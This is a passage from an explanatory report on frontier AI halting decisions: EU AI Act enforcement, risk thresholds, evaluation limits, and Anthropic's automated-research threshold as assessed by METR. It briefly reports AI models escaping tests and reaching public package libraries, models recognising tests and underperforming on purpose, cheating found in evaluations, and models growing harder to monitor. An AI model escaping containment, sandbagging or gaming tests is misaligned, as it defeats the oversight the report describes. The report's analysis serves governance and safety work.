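| 91 | Demand documents and information | To check compliance |
| 92 | Evaluate a model itself or appoint experts to do it | The information is not enough to judge compliance, or the Commission is investigating systemic risk |
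| 93 | Request safeguards | An evaluation has raised a "serious and substantiated concern" of systemic risk |
| 93 | Request that a company restrict, withdraw or recall a model | Where necessary and appropriate |
| 101 | Impose a fine | The company broke the rules intentionally or negligently, or refused information, access or a requested measure |

A company that refuses a "request" under Article 93 can be fined. The maximum is 3 percent of yearly worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*. If Tarn had a turnover of €10 billion, it could be fined up to €300 million. If each week's delay to Heron cost Tarn €50 million, that fine would equal the cost of a six-week delay. Losing the European market could cost Tarn far more than the fine.

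The European Commission's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* (2026), in force since 10 August, sets out the detailed procedure. For an evaluation, the Commission can demand the model's weights, its source code and access to the computers that host it. It can also make the company switch off any logging that would let staff watch the testers, since a company that knew the test questions could prepare its model for them.

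The Commission can order interim measures, such as keeping a model off the market, before it opens formal proceedings if there is an urgent risk of serious harm and it has provisionally found a breach of the Act. This power is the Act's closest equivalent to the FDA's clinical hold, but the Commission has to establish more than the FDA, which can impose a hold solely because information is missing.

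The power to restrict, withdraw or recall a model applies to its availability on the market, so a company could lose its European customers and keep training. A request for safeguards might extend beyond the market. Harshvardhan Pandit, a researcher at Trinity College Dublin, told Soares that regulators should specify which safeguards they could require, and suggested cutting off a model's internet access until the company has fixed a safety problem. He also warned that a provider could say it had shut down the offending model and was using another.

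The Commission can also open a dialogue with the company before requesting a measure, and it can make any commitments the company offers binding. A company could, for example, offer to pause a training run. If it then broke that commitment, the Commission could reopen the case.

To use these powers, the AI Office needs staff who can test a frontier model and find the flaws in a company's account of it. Earlier in 2026, 40 of its 140 staff worked on AI safety, Pisonero Hernández reported for Agence Europe, a Brussels news service. The experts who led the drafting had wanted 100 people in the safety unit and 200 working on the Act overall. Brando Benifei, who led the European Parliament's negotiations on the Act, believes the AI Office has the legal powers it needs but still lacks the political backing, money and expertise. In November 2026, three civil society groups urged EU leaders to build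 the capacity to check what companies report, because the strictest duties depend on the companies' own declarations. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) summarises their letter.

### The research exemption

All these powers depend on the Act applying. Article 2(8) excludes "any research, testing or development activity" on a model before it goes on the market, and the Act's definition of a general-purpose model leaves out models in research, development or prototyping before release. If these exclusions mean what they appear to mean, the part of Measure 4.2 that covers development is not legally enforceable until the model is released. A signatory that kept training an unreleased model despite an unacceptable risk would then break its commitment but face no fine.

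Barry Scannell, a partner at the law firm William Fry, takes that view. He told Euronews that the Act "very clearly doesn't apply to the development and testing activity", according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026). Gianmarco Gori of the Vrije Universiteit Brussel is less sure. He told Soares that the Act is product legislation, focused on placing things on the market, and that applying its powers to unreleased models raises complex questions of interpretation.

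The Commission holds that the duties apply to a model "from the start of its large pre-training run until its retirement". Some of the Act's text supports this. Article 55 requires companies to mitigate risks from a model's development as well as from its release and use. The Act's preamble states that models with systemic risk should always be subject to the relevant duties, but the next sentence repeats the exclusion for models used only for research and development before release.

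Both sides could be right about a model that the company later sells. Once Heron is on the European market, the Commission could ask how Tarn managed the risks during training and fine the company for failures up to five years after the conduct ended. That prospect might make Tarn more careful in May, but it would not let anyone order Tarn to stop then, and it would matter little if Tarn never released Heron.

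The harder case is a model that escapes before release, as happened in the tests at OpenAI and Anthropic in 2026. Bot Mutiny reports that a Commission official told Euronews, "We won't enforce in the testing phase," but added that the Act becomes enforceable if a model escapes and affects the EU market. The Commission compares this to a virus escaping from a laboratory. Scannell called it "a bit of a stretch" to say that a developer had put an escaped agent into service.

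The Commission could also argue that the exemption doesn't cover testing in real-world conditions. However, the Act defines such testing as a temporary trial of an AI system for its intended purpose, and an accidental break-in doesn't easily fit that definition. Release dates could also matter, because the exemption covers only work done before a model goes on the market. A company could not easily rely on it for a model already on sale in the EU. The Next Web identified one of the two models in OpenAI's breach of Hugging Face as Sol, the company's flagship.

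Even if the official's reading prevails, the rule would be a poor way to make developers halt. The Commission could punish Tarn if Heron escaped in June, but it could not have made Tarn stop in May, when Tarn could already foresee the risk.

### The inquiries into OpenAI and Anthropic

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information to more than 30 companies on 24 August 2026, three weeks after its powers took effect. The requests covered protection against security threats, access for outside testers and the monitoring of models after release. Companies whose models pose systemic risk got additional questions about Article 55, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*.

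By September the Commission had also acknowledged that OpenAI failed to file a report the Act required about an incident in May, when OpenAI models escaped a test and interacted with RubyGems, a public library of software packages. Under the Code, a company must report a serious cybersecurity breach within five days of learning that its model was involved. If the Act required a report on the May incident, the exemption cannot cover everything that happens in a test.

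In October the inquiry narrowed to OpenAI and Anthropic. Both had already handed over documents voluntarily, but the AI Office judged these insufficient and sent formal requests, according to Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026), cited in Constantin's *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (2026). The Commission asked both companies how many incidents there had been, where the EU was affected and what they had changed in response. It also asked about reports that new frontier models are becoming harder to monitor.

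On 4 December Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of both companies. These could open in December or slip to January, according to *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026). A spokesperson confirmed only that the Commission had sent requests for information and was assessing the replies. Bloomberg's sources suggested that the Commission could get around the exemption by treating the incidents as a failure to assess risk during internal research. The investigations would then examine the companies' decisions before the escapes as well as the damage afterwards. This would bring the Commission closer to enforcing Measure 4.2 as written, though it would still have to explain why internal research falls under the Act.

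Opening an investigation would not mean that either company had broken the law. Before imposing a fine, the Commission would have to send the company its preliminary findings and give it at least 21 days to reply. The company could then challenge the fine before the EU's Court of Justice, which would make the final decision on how far the exemption extends.

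## How much risk should trigger a halt

The EU's Code of Practice requires a company to state how much risk it will accept, but sets no limit itself. Whoever sets the limit could cap the total risk, cap only the risk that one model adds, or weigh the risk against the benefits of going ahead. Most AI companies instead choose a level of capability and treat reaching it as a sign that the risk has become too high.

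### The trigger probability

The simplest decision rule compares the expected harm with the cost of waiting. A developer should halt if

p × H > C, or equivalently p > C / H

A developer should halt if going ahead now, instead of waiting, is too likely to cause a given harm. The threshold probability is the loss from delay divided by the size of the harm. If the harm would be a thousand times as bad as the delay, the developer should halt at any probability above 0.1 percent.

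Suppose Tarn, the invented company, could make its Heron model safe by waiting 20 weeks at €50 million a week, and a disaster would do €1 trillion of damage. The delay would cost €1 billion, which is 0.1 percent of the damage, so the trigger is a 0.1 percent chance of disaster. Each of the other rows below changes one assumption.

| Assumption | Cost of delay | Harm the halt could prevent | Trigger |
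| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Starting estimates | €1 billion | €1 trillion | 0.1% |
| The disaster is ten times worse | €1 billion | €10 trillion | 0.01% |
| Waiting removes only a quarter of the risk | €1 billion | €250 billion | 0.4% |
| Customers have no substitute and lose another €4 billion | €5 billion | €1 trillion | 0.5% |
| Customers switch to rivals, so society loses only €100 million | €100 million | €1 trillion | 0.01% |
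| Tarn counts only its owners' losses, at most €20 billion | €1 billion | €20 billion | 5% |

Tarn's owners can't lose more than the company is worth, so if they think only of themselves they will accept fifty times the risk in the starting case. They will also count every lost sale as a cost, even though much of that money may go to a rival, with little loss to society. Both errors raise the level of risk that triggers a halt, which is a good reason not to let the company set that level alone.

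### What delay gives up

Some people reject any duty to halt because delay would forfeit benefits. The investor Marc Andreessen wrote in *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (2023) that "any deceleration of AI will cost lives". But a halt on the next model would forfeit only what that model would add, and the benefits that existing models already provide would remain. According to Anthropic's *2026 Public Benefit Report* (2026), the World Health Organization's Africa office now produces its Ebola situation report in under an hour instead of up to a day, and security teams have used Claude to find more than 33,000 serious flaws in widely used software.

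That could still be a lot if the next model were superintelligent and could cure most diseases. The blog post *When You Don't Know the Optimal Answer, the Marginal Answer Might Still Suffice* describes a choice between superintelligence now, with a 5 percent risk of human extinction, and superintelligence in ten years, with a 1 percent risk. Waiting cuts the risk by four percentage points, so it is the better choice if extinction is more than 25 times as bad as a ten-year delay.

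Whether extinction is that much worse depends on whose lives count. About 60 million people die each year, or 600 million in ten years. A 4 percent chance of killing all 8.2 billion people alive today amounts to about 330 million expected deaths. If only people alive today matter, and superintelligence would prevent well over half of those 600 million deaths, going ahead saves more lives in expectation. Counting future generations reverses the answer. The philosopher Nick Bostrom calculated in *Astronomical Waste* (2003) that, for someone who gives all possible future lives equal weight, cutting the risk of extinction by one percentage point would justify a delay of more than 10 million years.

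The large benefits superintelligence could bring are a reason to set a higher risk threshold for halting, but they don't rule out a duty to halt, even if only people alive today count. If the risk of going ahead now were 10 percent instead of 5, waiting would save more lives, even if superintelligence could have prevented every death during the wait.

### A ceiling on absolute risk

If benefits can always outweigh risks, a large enough benefit can justify almost any danger, even to people who never agreed to it and gain little. A fixed ceiling on absolute risk protects them. It also stays the same when a rival becomes more reckless, and a company can't raise it after seeing an inconvenient result.

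*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) describes such ceilings in other dangerous industries. In US aviation, the chance of a failure that would prevent a plane from continuing to fly and landing safely should be no more than 1 in a billion per flight hour. Britain's nuclear regulator considers a plant unacceptable if it gives a member of the public more than a 1 in 10,000 chance of death each year, and broadly acceptable if the chance is below 1 in a million. When a risk falls between two such limits, many industries require operators to keep reducing it until the cost of doing more would be grossly disproportionate to the benefit.

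By these standards, a trigger of 0.1 percent is very lax for an AI catastrophe that could kill everyone. A 0.1 percent chance of such a catastrophe each year would give each person a 1 in 1,000 annual chance of dying in it, ten times the level the British nuclear regulator finds unacceptable. The formula can also give a much lower trigger, since most people would consider extinction far more than a thousand times as bad as a delay.

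Some regulators are especially strict about large accidents. The Dutch nuclear limit is 1 in 100,000 a year for an accident that kills 10 people and 1 in a billion a year for one that kills 1,000. The limit becomes ten thousand times stricter when the number of deaths rises a hundredfold. Extending the same rule to a million deaths would set the limit at 1 in a quadrillion a year, and no test of an AI model could show that the risk was that low.

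Other industries' risk limits differ too much to determine what the limit for AI should be. For an accident that kills 1,000 people, British rules on transporting dangerous substances treat a yearly chance above 1 in 10,000 as unacceptable. The Swiss limit for fixed installations and tunnels is 1 in a billion.

A ceiling also has to specify which risks it covers. US regulators used to set a limit of 30 in a million for each of three dangers from a rocket launch, then replaced them with a limit of 100 in a million for all three together. An AI ceiling could cover one model, one company or the whole industry. If five companies each released four models a year, and each model had a separate 0.1 percent chance of causing a disaster, the total chance would be about 2 percent a year.

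Koessler and her co-authors argue that whoever sets a limit should take benefits into account, even if nobody considers them again when applying it. This combines the advantages of a ceiling with those of weighing benefits, because people argue about the benefits before a company has a finished product to sell. The benefits are still hard to measure. Maritime regulators borrowed a ratio of risk to benefit from aviation and used company revenue to estimate the benefits, but revenue would miss much of the value of a scientific discovery made with AI.

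### The risk that one developer adds

A ceiling on absolute risk can require a halt that makes nobody safer. If criminals can already get the same help from a rival's public model, stopping Heron deprives Tarn's customers of a useful product and may not prevent any attacks. A limit on marginal risk counts only the danger that Heron adds. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) applies this reasoning to models that anyone can download, and considers the added risk minimal if a model only copies abilities already cheap and accessible. It also warns that a comparison on release day can miss later harm, because users can train away a model's protections.

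Marginal risk is usually easier to measure than absolute risk, since testers can compare two models without knowing how likely a catastrophe is. But the result depends on the baseline. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* found that companies are inconsistent about whether they compare a new model with the technology of, say, 2023 or with the riskiest models already available.

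Suppose an amateur with 2023 technology has a 2 percent chance of making a dangerous weapon, and each new model raises that chance by 0.9 percentage points. A rule that lets each model add up to one point to the current risk never stops a model, and after ten models the chance is 11 percent. A rule that allows up to five points above the 2023 level stops the sixth model. Limits set as a percentage of the current risk are even worse, because if each model may be 10 percent riskier than the last, the risk can grow almost tenfold in 24 models. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) warns that using existing models as the baseline could easily produce this kind of exponential growth.

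A developer can be right that it adds little risk even when the total risk is very high. The forum post *marginal risk is bs* calls the concept of marginal risk an excuse to keep building dangerous systems. A commenter on the post imagined three developers, each independently 80 percent likely to cause harm. The chance that at least one causes harm is 1 − 0.2³, or 99.2 percent. If one drops out, the chance is still 96 percent, so each developer adds only 3.2 percentage points.

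If the harm were 20 times as bad as one developer's delay, the trigger would be a 5 percent risk. Each developer could correctly conclude that halting alone wasn't worth the delay. But if all three halted together, they would accept three delays to avoid an expected harm almost 20 times as bad as one. Marginal risk is therefore a reasonable guide for a developer that can't influence the others, but a poor one for a government that can stop all three.

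A developer's claim that it adds little risk is often doubtful. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) lists conditions that must hold before a company can weaken its safeguards to match a rival's without increasing the risk of misuse. Criminals must know about the rival's model, be able to switch to it easily and gain nothing from using both. Other harms increase with each additional model or user. Bad health advice reaches more people, and if two models each have an independent 1 percent chance of escaping control, the chance that at least one escapes is almost 2 percent. The company also has to judge its rival's safeguards, often without being able to inspect them.

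The same brief compares AI companies to five asbestos mines that employ the same worker, where exposure at any two is enough to cause a fatal cancer. Each mine's owner could argue that protecting the worker would have made no difference because the other mines didn't, yet some courts would hold all five liable. By October 2025, at least six of the thirteen organisations with published safety frameworks had referred, explicitly or implicitly, to risk relative to competitors' models.

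### When Anthropic relies on marginal risk

Anthropic's current policy allows the company to use this argument, with conditions. The conditions apply if Anthropic finds that AI systems like its own pose a high absolute risk across the industry, and relies partly on marginal risk to justify going ahead. Anthropic must then add four things to its Risk Report:

- how its models and safeguards compare with those of its competitors;
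- how that comparison affected its assessment of the risk;
- any benefits of keeping its existing models or building more capable ones;
- what it has done to warn the public and encourage regulation.

If marginal risk plays "a major role" in the decision, the report also needs the approval of the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust.

The policy also requires Anthropic to acknowledge significant absolute risks even when its own contribution is small, which is an advantage over a marginal-risk rule that leaves out the total risk. But the policy doesn't define "high" or "major" with numbers, and it describes the risks from other companies' systems as "unavoidably posed". Whether they are unavoidable depends partly on whether Anthropic and its competitors could agree to stop together.

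Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report covers both absolute and marginal risk, according to the commentary *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026). In the report, Anthropic raised its rating of the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned AI in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low", according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. Neither rating specifies whether the risk is above or below 0.1 percent.

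### Capability as a stand-in for risk

Most developers avoid stating a probability. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) notes that they usually express acceptable risk through capability thresholds. Thresholds are practical because a developer can test whether a model helps people make a pathogen, but can't test how many people will try. It can also act on a test result without waiting for experts to agree on the odds of an attack.

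A capability threshold limits risk only if someone has worked out how capability relates to risk. Tarn's original trigger was a model that gave an amateur a better than 10 percent chance of making and releasing a biological weapon. If the chance of an amateur trying were 1 percent each year, a model just below the trigger would create a 0.1 percent yearly risk. If the chance of an attempt were 20 percent, the same model would create a 2 percent risk. Safeguards that stopped 95 percent of attempts would bring that risk back to 0.1 percent.

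Koessler and her co-authors recommend doing this calculation in reverse. A regulator or company sets a limit on risk, maps the ways a model could cause harm, and then identifies the capability at which the risk would exceed the limit. Neither can easily do this alone, because companies know most about their models while governments hold the intelligence on possible attackers. In November 2025 an update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) found that clear methods for linking capabilities to acceptable risk were still lacking. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored every company below 25 percent on defining its risk tolerance in terms that outsiders could verify.

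Capability can also reach a threshold while the risk is still low. In its November 2026 *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from its July models was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. These findings are compatible because an early warning should come before the danger. A company could reasonably respond to such a warning with stronger safeguards and reserve a halt for a higher threshold.

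### Whether anyone can estimate the probability

The main objection to numerical limits is that nobody can yet estimate the risks reliably. Koessler and colleagues largely agree. There are few past incidents to learn from, the worst outcomes may be unprecedented, and researchers don't understand well why models fail. Errors can also multiply. If a disaster requires five steps and an analyst's estimate of the probability of each is three times too low, the final estimate will be 243 times too low.

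A numerical limit also gives companies a reason to produce low estimates. One remedy is to have different assessors estimate different parts of the risk. For example, one could estimate how much a model helps an attacker plan a biological weapon, and another how much it helps them obtain the materials. This makes it harder for any one assessor to skew the overall estimate.

Some researchers have started to quantify AI risk. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) uses historical frequencies, past cases and expert judgement to estimate the risk without language models, and then estimates how much the models add. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) applies a similar method to crimes such as ransomware attacks on small businesses. Cybercrime suits this approach because it has a long record of incidents, but there is no historical rate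 for AI systems escaping human control.

Others have proposed ways to turn risk estimates into decisions. Caputo, Campos and colleagues (2025), in *Risk Tiers*, recommend defining categories by expected harm and fixing the response to each in advance. *CENTRY* (2026) proposes a "risk budget" that limits how much risk each component of an AI system may contribute, with estimates updated as the system's behaviour changes.

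For now, Koessler and her co-authors want numerical limits to inform decisions but not determine them. A company could use a limit to help set its capability thresholds, and if it exceeded the limit, it could be required to notify its board or a regulator, which might have the power to veto a release. They consider regulators the most legitimate bodies to set the limits, because the public bears the risk. Letting weak estimates inform decisions is reasonable, since a company that releases a model accepts some probability of disaster even if it refuses to choose a number.

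### Who has to prove what

When estimates are this uncertain, the burden of proof can decide the outcome. Suppose the trigger for a halt is a 0.1 percent probability of a €1 trillion disaster, and half of Tarn's advisers put the probability at 0.01 percent while the other half put it at 1 percent. Tarn goes ahead if critics must show that Heron is dangerous, because the lower estimate may be right, but it halts if it must show that Heron is safe, because the higher estimate may be right.

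The formula supports a halt in this case. If both estimates are equally likely to be right, the average probability is about 0.5 percent, five times the trigger. The higher estimate accounts for almost all of that average, so uncertainty about a very large harm is often a reason for caution.

There are other good reasons to put the burden of proof on the developer, which knows the most about the model, controls most of the tests and profits from a release. A mistaken halt causes delay, but a mistaken release may be impossible to undo. OpenAI in effect accepted this burden in August 2026, when it slowed the release of Astra because it could not rule out critical cyber capabilities, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). In the same article, Anthropic says it is less confident than before in its assessment of an unreleased model because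 its most concrete tests no longer registered improvements. If critics had to prove that a model was dangerous, the loss of informative tests would make it easier for the developer to proceed.

Opponents of a strict burden of proof argue that it would halt harmless models along with dangerous ones, because nobody can prove a general-purpose model safe. They also argue that it would be hardest on developers that admit their doubts. These are strong objections to demanding certainty, but weaker ones to asking a developer to show, with a stated level of confidence, that the risk is below a limit.

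A short halt can also provide the missing evidence. If Tarn goes ahead at once, the expected harm is about €5 billion. Waiting the full 20 weeks costs €1 billion. Suppose that four weeks of testing, at a cost of €200 million, would reveal which advisers were right. Half the time Tarn would then release Heron, with an expected harm of €100 million, and half the time it would wait another 20 weeks. The average total, including testing, is €750 million, less than either alternative. A real test would be less conclusive, but it could still be worth a few weeks' delay.

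## How to tell whether a trigger has been reached

In the example, four weeks of testing settled the argument between Tarn's advisers only because the test was perfect. A real test measures how well a model does on a set of tasks, and someone then has to judge from the scores whether the model has reached a threshold, such as the ability to replace a company's researchers. Both the measurement and the judgment can be wrong, and many of the known errors make a model look less capable than it is.

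### From task results to a threshold

Suppose Tarn must halt if a model can do the work of its research staff, and wants to know whether Heron can.

1. Tarn's engineers choose 60 research jobs with checkable answers, such as making a training program run faster. They do each job themselves and record how long it takes.
2. They give Heron the same instructions, tools and computing power, and let it try each job ten times.
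3. Software scores the attempts, and people read a sample of them to look for cheating.
4. The engineers compare Heron's success rate with the time each job took them. Heron succeeds half the time on jobs that took a person about 12 hours, and rarely on jobs that took a week.
5. Tarn's managers decide whether a model with that record could replace the research staff.

METR uses a method much like the first four steps to calculate a model's time horizon, which is the length of task, measured in human working time, that the model has a 50% chance of completing.

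The fifth step requires judgement. Researchers also choose which questions to study and notice when a result makes no sense, and these skills are hard to score. A model could therefore pass all 60 jobs and still be a poor researcher. But once a model passes them all, the test can't measure how far its abilities exceed the test. In a forum discussion started by wunan, a critic pointed out that models were close to passing all of Anthropic's tests of AI research ability, and that the company had little other evidence to rule out a dramatic acceleration.

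### Why tests understate ability

A model may fail a task because of a poor prompt, missing tools or bad luck. If Heron breaks into a certain network on 2 percent of attempts, a tester who tries ten times will probably see only failures, but a criminal who tries a hundred times has an 87 percent chance of getting in. The first version of Anthropic's policy called for testers to use 1 percent of compute to draw out a model's abilities. In 2024 Anthropic replaced that figure with a general requirement to match the effort it expected from attackers. This is a better aim, but outsiders can't easily check whether testers have met it.

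A model's abilities also grow after a test, as developers train it further and build better tools for it. Anthropic's 2024 policy required a full assessment whenever effective compute (computing power adjusted for better algorithms) had grown fourfold, or after six months of improvements since pretraining. The earlier limit was three months, but Anthropic found that this pushed its teams to run tests often instead of improving them.

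A model may also recognise a test and deliberately do badly. METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) describes a check for this on OpenAI's GPT-5. An AI reviewer read the model's written reasoning, which helped METR conclude that GPT-5 was unlikely to be underperforming on purpose. The reviewer also found many cases of cheating. OpenAI's answers to a checklist gave METR more confidence that the results weren't misleading. These checks work only if the model's reasoning is readable and honest and the developer's answers are accurate. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, lists several such limitations: its models might recognise tests more often than the company believes, or have stronger hidden abilities, and either could change suddenly as models grow.

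Studies that measure how much AI helps people can also understate its effect. In a 2025 trial, METR randomly decided whether experienced programmers could use AI on each task. They took 19 percent longer with AI, though they believed it had saved them time. In a later round, METR (2026) reported that 30 to 50 percent of the programmers said they had held back some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. That round was therefore missing some of the tasks where AI probably helped most, and METR considered its estimate a likely lower bound on how much time AI saved.

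### What a clear result is worth

Suppose that 20 percent of new frontier models are dangerous, and that a test catches 80 percent of the dangerous ones and wrongly flags 10 percent of the safe ones. Out of 1,000 models, 200 are dangerous, and the test flags 160 of them and misses 40. It clears 720 of the 800 safe models and flags the other 80. Of the 760 models the test clears, 40 are dangerous, or about 5 percent. Of the 240 it flags, 160 are dangerous, or 67 percent. Each of the other rows below changes one assumption.

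| Assumption | Chance of danger after a clear result | Chance of danger after a flag |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Starting figures | 5% | 67% |
| Weak prompting means the test catches only 50% of dangerous models | 12% | 56% |
| Half of all models are dangerous | 18% | 89% |
| The test wrongly flags 30% of safe models | 7% | 40% |

How a developer should act on these results depends on its standard of evidence. One standard requires a halt only if the developer is confident, say 95 percent sure, that the threshold is met. A flag isn't enough for that, because there is still a one in three chance that the model is safe. The other standard requires a halt unless the developer can rule out that the threshold is met, say by getting the chance of danger below 1 percent. A clear result isn't enough for that. With the starting figures, the developer may therefore continue under the first standard and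 must halt under the second, whatever the test result.

More tests would help if their errors were independent. After a second clear result the chance of danger would fall to 1.2 percent, and after a fourth to 0.06 percent, which is below the 0.1 percent trigger calculated earlier for Heron. But tests often share flaws. If 20 of the 40 missed models could recognise and pass any test of this kind, repeating the test would never bring the chance below 2.7 percent (20 out of 740). A different kind of evidence, such as a study of the model's internal workings, could then be more useful than another test.

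The designers of a clinical trial can set its error rates in advance, but an AI developer has to guess most of the error rates of a test, because nobody has a large collection of models known to be dangerous to try it on. A developer can train a model to hide an ability and see whether testers find it, though a model that learned to hide an ability on its own might hide it in a different way.

The "cannot rule out" standard stops many safe models, but it is still the better one when a mistake could be catastrophic. Companies have sometimes used it, as OpenAI did with Astra's cyber abilities in August 2026. Anthropic's 2024 policy was similar, since it required the company to make the case that a model was far enough from each threshold. Under the current policy, however, the automated-research threshold counts as met only if Anthropic determines that it is.

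### Anthropic's automated-research threshold

The threshold is meant to mark the start of "dramatic recursive self-improvement", in which AI speeds up the research that produces better AI. The first of its two conditions is that a model can replace all of Anthropic's researchers and engineers. Anthropic does not think Mythos 5.2, which it released in November 2026, is close to meeting this condition. The dispute is about the second condition, that the rate of progress has doubled, largely because of automation.

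In the policy's example, computing power and algorithmic efficiency each normally triple in a year, for a combined ninefold gain. Doubled progress would fit two years of gains into one, for an 81-fold gain.

The policy warns that doubling researchers' productivity is not the same as doubling progress. Suppose AI doubled the pace of algorithmic progress, so that algorithms became nine times as efficient in a year rather than the usual three times, while computing power still tripled. The total gain would be 27-fold, or a year and a half of normal progress. Doubling progress would take an 81-fold gain, so algorithms would have to improve 27-fold, as much as they normally do in three years.

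The pace must be double the rate Anthropic would expect without significant help from AI, and also double the fastest rate it has sustained without that help over at least three generations of models. Even greater acceleration must also seem likely if the trend continues.

Anthropic said its April revision of this definition, in version 3.1, was mostly clarification but included some substantive changes. Version 3.4, from July, settled how to treat a case where AI only makes up for a slowdown elsewhere. If progress would have fallen to threefold a year without AI, but AI kept it at ninefold, progress would be twice as fast as without AI but no faster than before. Anthropic doesn't count this as crossing the threshold, because the trend might just continue at the same pace.

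That is a sensible reading of a threshold meant to detect runaway improvement. But the revision took effect on 8 July, a week before the date by which METR later thought Anthropic might already have crossed the threshold. Even if each revision is reasonable, outsiders can't hold a company to a definition it keeps changing as it approaches the threshold. Anthropic wrote that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".

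### The evidence before November

In its February 2026 Risk Report, Anthropic argued that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6, or any less capable Anthropic model, automating research, relying partly on a survey of its employees who used Opus 4.6. METR (2026) found that the survey provided little evidence about the overall risk because the sample was too small and the questions weren't detailed enough. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no" and overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly speed up research before fully automating it.

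METR still agreed with the report's conclusion, but for other reasons, including its own tests of the model. If it had seen only the evidence in the original report, it would probably have disagreed. Reviewers therefore need to judge a company's evidence separately from its conclusion, since a company can reach a correct conclusion from weak evidence by luck.

Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had similar doubts about a later survey. In *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, it asked what the survey question had been and how long staff had spent answering it, and asked Anthropic to say so if it didn't consider the survey very meaningful.

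By August, Anthropic was telling the public that AI had made its research much faster, though less than twice as fast. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic was less certain in the unredacted Risk Report. Its central estimate there was a speedup of just under 2x. Anthropic thought this was more likely too high than too low, but said the true figure could plausibly be above 2x.

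METR calculated from the private report that one indicator implied a factor of 1.97. In the policy's example, that would mean a 76-fold yearly gain instead of an 81-fold one, a difference far too small to measure reliably. METR suggested that "roughly 2" would have been more informative than "less than 2". Most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking that the models Anthropic had in mid-July had not crossed the threshold.

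Anthropic could therefore reasonably answer no in August under the "threshold is met" standard, but it would have had to answer yes under the "cannot rule out" standard, because it considered a figure above 2 plausible in its private report.

### METR's November assessment

Between 12 August and 29 October 2026, the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff examined how fast Anthropic was improving its models. They interviewed about 15 employees and reviewed internal data on test results, computing power, staff numbers and AI use, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026).

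The main measure was Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. METR compared how fast the score had risen before and after October 2025. The later rate was 1.9 times the earlier one, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other analyses of the data gave ratios between 1.1 and 2.9.

METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times as fast. The result may not apply to messier work, where answers are hard to score.

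When METR included models from all developers, the figure fell to 1.4. METR suggested that Anthropic's earlier scores might have been too low, making its later progress look faster, or that Anthropic's models might be less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' models. If the earlier scores were too low, some of the acceleration wasn't real.

Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR was confident that faster growth in computing power did not explain the acceleration. METR tentatively put AI's share of the current acceleration at about 80 percent, though it thought other factors had probably mattered more in late 2025.

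Even if these central estimates are right, they don't show that Anthropic had crossed its threshold, which is double the rate of progress expected without AI. If progress has doubled and AI is responsible for 80 percent of the increase, Anthropic would be moving at 1.2 times its old pace without AI. Its actual pace is only 1.67 times that. The estimates are uncertain enough that the true ratio could be above or below 2.

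METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. A simple extrapolation in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) puts full recursive self-improvement perhaps less than a year away. One year of data with a wide margin of error is weak evidence for that estimate, but it shows why waiting for a precise measurement could be dangerous.

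Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). The assessment discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk, and it described the types of evidence it had to leave out.

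### How Anthropic declared the threshold met

Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public at the time, and its position changed across three versions of its prospectus. On 26 October it warned investors that it might not notice a significant acceleration until afterwards. On 2 November it added that this had happened before, and that it might "imminently meet" the threshold. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) describes its announcement on 10 November that it had met the threshold.

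Anthropic based this decision on forecasts and the overall trend rather than on observations of current models. The day before, it had written that it did not think Mythos 5.2 had met the threshold, though it was uncertain. These statements can both be true because the policy allows Anthropic to count a doubling that it either observes or expects. Counting expected doublings is useful because benchmark scores come after the research that produced them, so a company that waits for the scores will make its safety decision late.

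The disadvantage is that outsiders can't check a forecast they haven't seen. The prospectus doesn't reveal which future models Anthropic had in mind, how much acceleration it expected or when. METR's list of redacted evidence includes forecasts of how future models will score.

Meeting the threshold did not by itself require a halt. It called for the measures in Anthropic's own plan:

- ambitious research projects on security against the best-resourced attackers;
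- central records of all critical AI development work, with AI searching them for threats from staff or from AI systems;
- systematic checks of Claude's behaviour and tendencies, including studies of its internal workings;
- an internal team better at finding ways past the safeguards than all the participants in its bug bounty programmes, which pay outsiders to find weaknesses;
- public reports on the results, with at least one outside reviewer.

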